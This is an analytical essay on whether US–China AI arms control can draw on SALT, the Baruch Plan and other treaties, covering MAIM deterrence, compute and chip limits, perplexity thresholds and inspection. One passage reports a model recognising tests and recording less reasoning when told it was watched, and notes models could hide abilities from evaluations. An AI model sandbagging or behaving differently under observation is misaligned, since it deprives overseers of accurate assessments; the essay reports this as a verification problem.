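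State ownership is missing too, but critics of the analogy rarely mention that this has an advantage. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at sites owned by civilian companies that play no part in national defence, because inspectors will find fewer military secrets there. Many commercial data centres are still closer to that description than a missile factory is, but this may soon change. Ferguson quotes a report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude in its Maven targeting system during the war with Iran, and Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025.

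AI also fails the condition of low commercial value, since models, unlike missiles, earn billions. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar difficulty between the world wars, when the great powers could not limit mechanised armies because civilian factories could quickly switch to making military vehicles. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easy to check, but the economy would have lost their value. A cap on frontier training would sacrifice less economic value, because people could keep using existing models.

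By 1969 both superpowers had lived through the Cuban missile crisis. Several scholars Hatz reviews think AI has had no shock comparable to Hiroshima. Two events in 2026 came closer. Mythos pushed Washington towards talks, and the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its work. But both involved American systems, so Beijing may see them as American problems.

Even a great shock may not be enough. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered plans that would normally have looked naive, such as giving an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. None of these plans were adopted. The shared experience of danger from AI is real but still weak.

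### Mutual vulnerability

Because of mutual vulnerability, neither side in SALT had to fear slightly misjudging the other's forces. An AI agreement would likewise be much safer if the loser of a secret race to superintelligence still had some way to defend itself.

If James Fearon is right that AGI could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, nuclear weapons will keep the United States and China vulnerable to each other whoever builds AGI first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are less confident. They distinguish between an AI that could cripple a rival's infrastructure without touching its nuclear forces and one that could make those forces useless. The second kind might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a defence that stopped every missile. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but a government that can't rule it out may not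 want to wait to find out.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival trying to use AI to dominate others sabotages the project before it succeeds. It might secretly spoil a training run, openly attack the computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because every state expects this response, none tries. States would have reason to act whether or not the rival could control its AI, since an uncontrolled system would endanger everyone and a controlled one would let the rival dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers.

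MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but its penalty is much smaller. Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and would lose 5 if a rival wrecked its project. It will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 95 percent. If a state values a successful nuclear first strike at 100 but would lose 10,000 in the retaliation, a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to stop it. MAIM therefore needs sabotage that almost never fails, unless states also fear that sabotage would lead to war, in which case that fear is the main deterrent.

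It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an attempt to build superintelligence could begin like any other training run. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January, and the Chinese government could not tell from outside whether that was an ordinary product or the start of a bid for dominance. A state would need to act early enough to stop such a bid, but not so early that it started a conflict over a commercial model. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call defining these thresholds a "wicked problem", meaning one without clear boundaries or a clear test of success.

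Governments could thwart sabotage by hiding data centres, protecting them or keeping copies of a model elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues want more openness about data centres, but a rival could use the same information that reassures it to choose targets. Under MAIM, that exposure is deliberate, as it was under the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers exposed to each other's missiles by restricting their defences. A similar agreement for AI would require states to leave their data centres open to attack, which would be hard to accept if their economies depended on them.

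The danger of escalation could grow with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better surveillance and computer security might make secret sabotage and hacking impossible, leaving only the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing on clear steps of escalation. This would save lives, but a missile strike on an American data centre would still be an attack on a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do see one advantage in MAIM, which is that it would slow down both sides if it worked, whereas in a race each side tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up.

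MAIM may also stop working as soon as one state builds superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence could last for decades because the first country to build nuclear missiles did not prevent others from building them. If superintelligence brings lasting dominance, the threat of sabotage can deter states only until one of them has it, and the pressure to strike early grows as that point approaches. Ferguson fears that China might take control of the waters around Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, before America's lead becomes decisive. He infers this from China's interests and cites no evidence of such a plan.

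Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, although neither yet had nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that a state may let a rival acquire an enormously important weapon rather than start a war to stop it. For now, the vulnerability that would make an AI agreement safer comes from nuclear weapons, and it will last only if AI can't overcome them.

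### How serious the differences are

| Condition | SALT | AI | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough parity | Soviet lead in launchers, American lead in warheads | Models are close, but America has far more compute | Partly |
| Mutual vulnerability | Each side could retaliate after a first strike | Nuclear forces still provide it, but sabotage may not | Partly, and perhaps not for long |
| A countable object | Silos and submarines | Chips and data centres, but not models | Partly |
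| Slow technical change | Slow for launchers, faster for warheads | The leading model changes within weeks or months | No |
| State ownership | Governments owned the missiles | Companies own most models and data centres | No |
| Low commercial value | Missiles earned nothing | Models earn billions | No |
| Shared experience of danger | Cuban missile crisis | Alarming incidents in 2026 | Weakly |

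These differences aren't all equally serious obstacles to an agreement. Parity helps explain when the Soviet Union signed, but limits could in principle compensate a weaker side in other ways. Private ownership means governments need domestic laws to carry out what they agree. Fast change and high commercial value are more serious obstacles to a halt, because no treaty wording can remove them, but they matter less for a cap that governments set above today's models and review often.

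SALT is also a single case, so it can't show which of its conditions were necessary. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers negotiated both to seek strategic stability and to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics, since they feared such challenges could lead to war. The United States and China could share a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. But Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and China wants the support of developing countries, so it may be reluctant to join the United States in restricting access.

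### The dispute over the analogy

People who disagree about AI arms control often agree about how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison stressed those differences but still favoured AI arms control between the United States and China. Ferguson also wants a détente based on AI arms control. He thinks China has rational reasons to fear an American lead, and that rivalry between the two states encourages American AI companies to behave like competing mafia families. An agreement between the governments would ease both problems.

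Ferguson compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The comparison supports his warning better than his remedy, because the superpowers agreed to no nuclear limits in those years and first capped their missiles 23 years after the first Soviet test. Ferguson could reply that they came close to nuclear war in the meantime.

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, call AI arms control a category error. They mean treaties that count and cap weapons. A cap on compute would instead limit one of the inputs to AI that they themselves want to deny to China.

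Dodge and Hochberg's political argument is harder to answer. They expect China to break any agreement while American courts enforce it at home, and they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. That history is more mixed than they suggest. The Soviet Union kept within SALT II's ceiling on ICBMs with multiple warheads, though it faced other accusations of cheating. According to Coe and Vaynman, British and French officials believed that the inspections in Germany worked while they lasted. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other countries knew about the German violations but lacked the will to respond, a problem that better inspections of data centres wouldn't solve either.

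Hatz defends the comparison differently. In the 43 works she reviewed, she found three uses for the nuclear case that do not require the technologies to be alike. Scholars can adapt its concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with deterrence. They can also learn from its mistakes, such as the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Finally, bold proposals for AI are easier to consider because governments once discussed such plans seriously.

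The differences between SALT and AI do little to weaken the argument if SALT is cited only to show that enemies can negotiate. But an argument from SALT that a cap on AI would hold needs the conditions in the table, most of which are missing or incomplete. Hatz's review can't settle how useful the analogy is, because she included only works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Scholars who thought the comparison pointless and wrote about something else would not appear among the 43.

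## Looking for closer precedents than SALT

SALT capped weapons that both sides already had in large numbers, whereas a halt to AGI would stop rivals from building something none of them has yet. In a true precedent, the leading powers would have given up a profitable technology, useful throughout the economy, before anyone built it, and each could have checked that the others kept their word. No historical case meets all these conditions. The most ambitious attempt was a 1946 American plan for atomic energy, which failed.

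### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when the United Nations set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study what followed for lessons about technologies such as AI. The State Department asked a committee to propose a policy. It was led by Dean Acheson, a senior official, and David Lilienthal, who had headed a public power company. A group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work.

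The consultants thought that inspections alone would fail. Most of the steps towards atomic power are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors at a national plant would have had to guess what its owners intended. A scientific committee of the UN commission later confirmed this overlap. The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and have a monopoly on "dangerous" activities, meaning those with military uses. Countries could run power stations on fuel from the Authority, but producing their own bomb material would be a violation, whatever the purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed.

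President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. In his speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the idea of an Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. According to OSTI's *international control*, enforcement was his only major change. Zaidi and Dafoe add two others: he left mining and refining to private industry, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan five days later.

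| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey of raw materials, then international control | Ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Production stops and disposal begins once control works | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Violations | International punishment, with no veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, and the veto stays |

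The two sides disagreed most seriously about who would take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits early on, while the United States could keep making bombs until the controls worked. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Moscow held only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and would have to show both before Washington decided whether to continue. The United States could have walked away after the survey with its bombs intact and a better knowledge of Soviet targets. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have taken the first risk by destroying its bombs and then relying on Soviet courts to punish Soviet violations.

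The veto got more attention. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a country. Baruch wanted to remove that right in atomic matters because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this quarrel pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, even by going to war, whatever the council had decided. They were probably right, but Baruch had little room to give way because he had told the American public so often that removing the veto was vital.

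The UN commission approved a report based on his plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* called it "a historic agreement". But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to a 1972 congressional study available from GovInfo, the Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports in 1948, and the General Assembly agreed to suspend the commission's work in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

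### Why it failed

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan in October 1946 as a way to preserve the American monopoly. He had some grounds, because the plan allowed only the Authority to do research on atomic explosives. If the agreement had collapsed after the United States gave up its bombs, American scientists would still have known how to build new ones, while Soviet scientists would have had much more to learn. A halt to AGI development would raise the same problem, because the leading developers would keep what they had learned. The Soviet Union also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority, as they dominated the United Nations.

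A fairer plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945, Joseph Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which uses documents from his archive. He approved a proposal for permanent international inspections in November 1946, but one of his scientific advisers had just warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all checks, so he may only have wanted a better position in the debate. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

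The Americans were hardly more sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI sees the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity. The archives suggest that the talks failed for a simpler reason, that the United States wanted to keep its bomb and the Soviet Union wanted to get one.

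American officials also misjudged their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need about 20 years to build a bomb. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant estimated three to four years, and the Soviet Union took four. Officials who believed Groves saw little need to bargain. Current estimates of the American lead in AI are much closer together, but a government could still overestimate its lead if it relied on whichever estimate suited its policy.

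Zaidi and Dafoe draw several other lessons. Personal ambition and domestic politics shaped the plan more than strategy did. Truman appointed Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and soon regretted it. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for a plan that others had written. The consultants also put too much hope in "denaturing", a way of treating reactor fuel so that it couldn't easily be used in bombs. Other scientists doubted the idea at once, and it never worked as hoped. An AI agreement designed around a technical safeguard that doesn't yet exist would carry a similar risk.

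Better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. The United States wanted enough inspections to rule out a secret Soviet programme, and Stalin feared that inspections on that scale would threaten his rule and help American bombers find targets. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement might have been possible only in very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or less conflict over Europe and Asia. They warn against reading too much into a single case, since one large shock could have changed the outcome. Some circumstances are also better today, since the great powers know much more about each other than they did in 1946.

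The Baruch Plan still belongs in the debate because, for a few months, the United States, then the only nuclear power, had an official policy of handing its most valuable technology to an international body. Hopes for cheap atomic power made nuclear technology seem widely useful, and the plan included checks on compliance. But the United States had already built the bomb, and it offered to give it up only in the plan's final stage.

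### Five treaties that took effect

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 stopped a race in battleships. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The Americans scrapped most of the big warships they were building. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total but accepted 60, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. It settled for less because the United States could afford to outbuild it, and because the Americans and British promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

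Battleships earned no money, although shipyards lost valuable contracts under the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty had no inspectors. Foreign naval officers could easily see a ship that took years to build, but they couldn't weigh it, and several later Japanese and Italian cruisers were heavier than the rules allowed. It also set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead, much as the superpowers added warheads under SALT. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended two years later. The treaty is good evidence that a weaker power may accept an unequal ratio. But China has only a fifth to a seventh of America's compute, so freezing today's shares would require it to accept a much lower ratio than Japan did.

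The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries access to nuclear power in return for a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but made an exception for the five that had already tested them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the agency can't punish anyone. Its board refers violations to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

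Iran's secret programme shows both the weakness and the value of this system. An Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002, before the IAEA found it. Inspectors then confirmed violations, sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspections. The United States left that deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran later began to breach it. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. Sweden, Japan and West Germany could have built them. South Africa did build six bombs, but dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Some of these countries relied on American protection, so the treaty doesn't deserve all the credit. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were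 vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of germ weapons but has no inspectors. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, a rare example of unilateral restraint by a leading power. His government gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons and considered germs unreliable, and medical and agricultural research could continue. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme came to light mainly through defectors, and Russia admitted it in 1992. The United States later rejected a proposed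 system of checks, partly because it feared they would expose companies' secrets, an objection that AI developers could easily repeat.

Those fears did not prevent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. The weapons had no commercial value, but many of the chemicals used to make them are also used in products such as plastics and pesticides, so the convention lets the industry keep operating but inspects it. A member may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The site's operators may then cover sensitive displays and log off their computers, provided they still address the inspectors' concerns. No member asked for a short-notice inspection in the convention's first 25 years,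 which suggests governments hesitate to use the strongest powers they have agreed to.

By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Syria joined in 2013, cheated by using chemical weapons again, and lost some of its rights as a member. The convention is the most useful of the five precedents for AI in one respect, because rival governments let foreign inspectors into companies that had trade secrets to protect. However, an inspector at a chemical plant can test a sample for a banned substance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

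The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited a product that companies wanted to keep selling. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and common in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, but they destroyed the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, had long resisted regulation. It cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. The prospect of limits had created a market for substitutes, which large chemical companies were well placed to sell.

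The Montreal Protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments turned this into a ban. Poorer countries got more time and, from 1990, money. Members couldn't trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so joining became the better choice for almost everyone. Governments report their own production, and scientists can check the total by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas had risen, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. The protocol has ended almost all production of the substances it controls. AI is a more difficult case because a company that stops selling CFCs can sell another coolant, while AGI may have no substitute. Specialised AI systems for medicine or engineering might replace some of the lost value, and a halt that allowed them would be easier for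 companies to accept.

### Scientists who held back

Scientists have sometimes stopped without a treaty. In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that could spread cancer or resist antibiotics. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with stricter rules for more dangerous experiments. The pause was short. The field was small enough that most of the leading researchers knew one another, and government agencies paid for much of the work and could refuse money to anyone who broke the rules. There was also no industry using the technology yet, though companies began to form soon afterwards, and by 1982 patients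 could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

Berg's appeal is the closest precedent for a short pause in AI, because it came before there were any products and concerned a technology that turned out to be useful in many industries. But scientists would have found it much harder to stop once companies had invested billions. The rules also did not bind the Soviet programme, which was trying to use the new methods to make better weapons.

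Human cloning is an example of longer restraint. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning babies, although the UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding. Nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born. But few people wanted cloned babies, and the method was dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Gene editing, a related case, shows how easily a scientist can break such a norm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, although scientists widely agreed that this was too risky. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

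### Does the claim of "no precedent" hold?

| Case | Did the leaders give it up? | Was it profitable and widely useful? | Before anyone built it? | How could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | Atomic power promised to be | No | Planned ownership and inspections |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | They accepted a cap | No | No, though they scrapped unfinished ships | By watching shipyards |
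| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No, but most other states did | Power was, and stayed legal | Yes, for most members | IAEA inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The United States did, the Soviet Union cheated | Biology was, and stayed legal | No | No inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Yes | Chemistry was, and stayed legal | No | OPCW inspectors, including at companies |
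| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Yes, but substitutes existed | No | National reports and air measurements |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes, for about seven months | Not yet | Yes | Informally, through colleagues and funders |
| Human cloning, since 1997 | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No | Yes | National laws |

Critics are right that no treaty has stopped the leading powers from building a general-purpose technology. The weapons treaties banned particular uses of physics, biology and chemistry and left the rest to industry. Even CFCs, the most profitable product in the table, had only a few uses, and other chemicals could replace them. A halt to AGI would forbid the product that companies and governments hope will make them rich.

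History does offer precedents for limiting a valuable technology. Governments ended the sale of CFCs while companies were still making money from them. International inspectors visit private chemical companies in the United States and China. Many countries that had the money and skill to build nuclear weapons renounced them. These cases fit a proposal to inspect data centres, or to ban a few dangerous uses of AI, far better than they fit a proposal for a complete halt.

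Even the narrower claim is weaker evidence than it seems. Governments have never seriously tried to negotiate a worldwide ban on electricity or computers, so there have been almost no failures as well as no successes. The Baruch Plan came closest, but it would have left countries free to build power stations.

### How the choice of cases misleads

Supporters of an agreement tend to study treaties that exist. All five arrangements that Wasil and colleagues examine took effect, including the IAEA and the two conventions on biological and chemical weapons. These cases are useful for learning how inspections work, but they can't show how often negotiations fail. Adding the Baruch Plan and the three failed attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons makes arms control's record look much worse. Successful bans may also have been the easy ones to accept. Chemical weapons, for instance, work poorly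 against soldiers with good protective equipment, so most armies gave up little.

Critics can mislead by choosing technologies that spread despite efforts to contain them. Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century, but Samuel Slater, a mill worker who had memorised the designs, emigrated and had similar machines running in Rhode Island by 1790. We can learn something about export controls from his case, but little about an agreement to stop, because Britain wanted to keep the machines for itself. Successful restraint is also easy to overlook, since a technology that nobody builds leaves few traces, and nobody can be sure whether rules or lack of interest prevented it. Critics can also define the category so narrowly that only AGI belongs to it, in which case the lack of a precedent follows from the definition.

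Whether a treaty seems to have worked also depends on when it is judged. The Washington Naval Treaty looked like a success in 1930 and a failure in 1937. In 1985, most people outside the Soviet Union did not know how badly it was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, so a survey of arms control written that year could easily have counted the convention as evidence that a ban can work without inspectors.

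## Choosing what to limit, how to check it and how long it would hold

Negotiators in 1922 could limit battleships by tonnage, but there is no comparable measure of a model's intelligence. An AI agreement would have to limit something that rises with intelligence, such as chips, data centres, the compute used in each training run, test scores, or how quickly one generation of models follows another. Chips and buildings are the easiest for inspectors to see, but developers learn to do more with the same equipment, so models could keep improving even if everyone obeyed the limit.

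### What an agreement could count

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years in making chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict some of the operations that training needs. William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, two of the co-authors, told Nautilus that a few governments could enforce the pause because so few companies can make the necessary equipment. One Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company makes their mirrors.

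The main weakness is that existing chips could go on training models for years, so governments would have to find, register and monitor them. Inference-only chips could also help with research, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. A small hidden stock of training chips could do more if inference-only chips handled the inference.

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" (2026) concentrates on data centres. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and all training takes place in audited data centres. This works only if the inspectors know about every large data centre. Starting in 2029 may also be too late. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI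 on its own* (2026) mentions an Anthropic co-founder who thinks AI could be improving itself without human help in 2027.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence in the foreseeable future, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would limit training compute, banning runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requiring oversight of those above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times the ceiling to train GPT-4, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale. Parties would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s, each running at half its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about four years to reach the ceiling.

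That makes the draft much stricter than existing rules. The American export rule of November 2026 starts at roughly fifty times the computing power of 16 H100s. A low threshold leaves a wide safety margin, but it also subjects thousands of universities and ordinary companies to inspection. Anthropic's proposed American law sets a higher threshold. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would face audits and reporting duties rather than a ban.

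A limit on capability would most directly target what people fear. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as the measure. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over texts the model hasn't trained on, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

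The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) to 0.91 (GPT-4), and then to 0.76 for a model that began producing important new mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47. Pachocki expects further abilities, which he can't predict, to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50 percent. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

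A perplexity limit has one big advantage over a compute limit, because perplexity falls as soon as a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model. But it misses improvements made after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on his blog, thezvi, that OpenAI's score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and step-by-step reasoning, which a perplexity limit would have allowed.

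The scores are also hard to compare. Developers use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently, and OpenAI reported results on its private code, so outsiders can't check them. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable. If it were 0.60, a drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would look like an improvement of about 10 percent but would remove half of the avoidable error. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

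Tests of specific abilities, such as hacking, avoid some of these problems, but a model that recognises a test might hide an ability that would put it over the limit. 80,000 Hours reports that testers found GPT-6 Astra recognised tests about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that researchers can't yet settle whether a model is hiding an ability by examining its internal workings, because their methods don't give evidence that experts generally accept.

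Amodei still prefers capability thresholds to compute ceilings, which he thinks developers can get round more easily (NDTV Profit). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would let a qualified agency set the thresholds but suggests no values. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to build the next one, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker.

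A waiting period slows development more as self-improvement speeds up. If a new generation takes 180 days and no work on the next one can begin during the wait, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 270 days and cut the pace by a third. If AI had shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen it to 120 days and cut the pace by three quarters. The real effect would be smaller, since a company could keep using its older models during the wait.

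It is very hard for outsiders to check whether a company is observing a waiting period. They can see when it releases a model, but only people inside know which model wrote the code for its successor. The exception for safety work is also wide, because research that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful. Amodei compared a speed limit on self-improvement to SALT and called it "just on the edge" of what is possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). SALT was easier to check, though, because satellites could see missile silos.

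| What the agreement counts | Can outsiders see it? | What could get past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fairly well, at the factory | Chips already sold, and better use of each chip |
| Data centres | Yes, if they are large | Small or hidden sites |
| Compute per training run | Only with access to the computers | More efficient training |
| Perplexity | Only with access to the model | Reasoning and training after pretraining |
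| Other measured abilities | Only with access to the model | Models that recognise tests |
| Time between generations | Hardly | Research labelled as safety work |

Limiting any one thing would not be enough. Limits on chips and data centres make the best foundation, because a state can check them without trusting the other side's engineers. The parties could then use capability tests to decide when to tighten those limits.

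### How a compute ceiling erodes

A fixed ceiling on compute gets weaker every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, so training became almost three times as efficient each year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, which makes the yearly improvement between 1.8 and 5.3 times. AI that helps with research could speed up these gains.

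Effective compute is the amount of physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the agreement began. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer that stays at the ceiling has 3 × 3 = 9 times its initial effective compute after two years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it has 6 × 6 = 36 times as much as it started with.

| Years since the agreement | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
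|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 |

If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer that stayed under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations could, after two years, train a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ operations at the start. If they became six times as efficient each year, the equivalent would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, probably more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. SALT's limits on launchers became less effective in a similar way as the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile.

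Negotiators could lower the ceiling as training becomes more efficient. It would have to fall by about 9 percent a month to offset threefold annual improvement, and by 14 percent a month for sixfold. A treaty that needed fresh consent for each cut would never keep up with that pace, so the parties would have to agree on a schedule in advance or let a technical body change the number. Anthropic suggests reviewing its own threshold at least once a year for this reason. Even with annual reviews, after a year of threefold improvement a company could escape the rule by building the equivalent of today's 10²⁵ model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

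MIRI's draft would also ban research that makes training much more efficient. This would address the cause of the erosion, but a new idea is far harder to detect than a building full of chips, and many scientists would object to a treaty that made some computer science illegal. The ceiling itself would slow this research somewhat, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The figures in the table are therefore probably too high for an agreement that also restricts large experiments, though nobody knows by how much.

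### Checking compliance, layer by layer

How good the checks must be depends on how big a violation must be to matter. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Five months would be about 500,000 chip-months. A state that hid 5,000 similar chips would need 100 months, or more than eight years, to do the same computation. Inspectors could therefore overlook many chips and still catch any dangerous violation.

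As training becomes more efficient, the hidden chips could train a model as good as Astra sooner. After two years, training would take them about 11 months if efficiency had improved threefold each year, and less than three months if it had improved sixfold each year. An inspection system that is good enough when the agreement begins may therefore be too weak two years later, even if it misses no more chips than before.

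Most proposals begin with **declarations**, in which each state lists its data centres, chips and large training runs. Declarations need no new technology and give inspectors claims to check, and a false one is easier to challenge than silence. But a declaration covers only what a state chooses to admit. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme, part of which was at those same sites.

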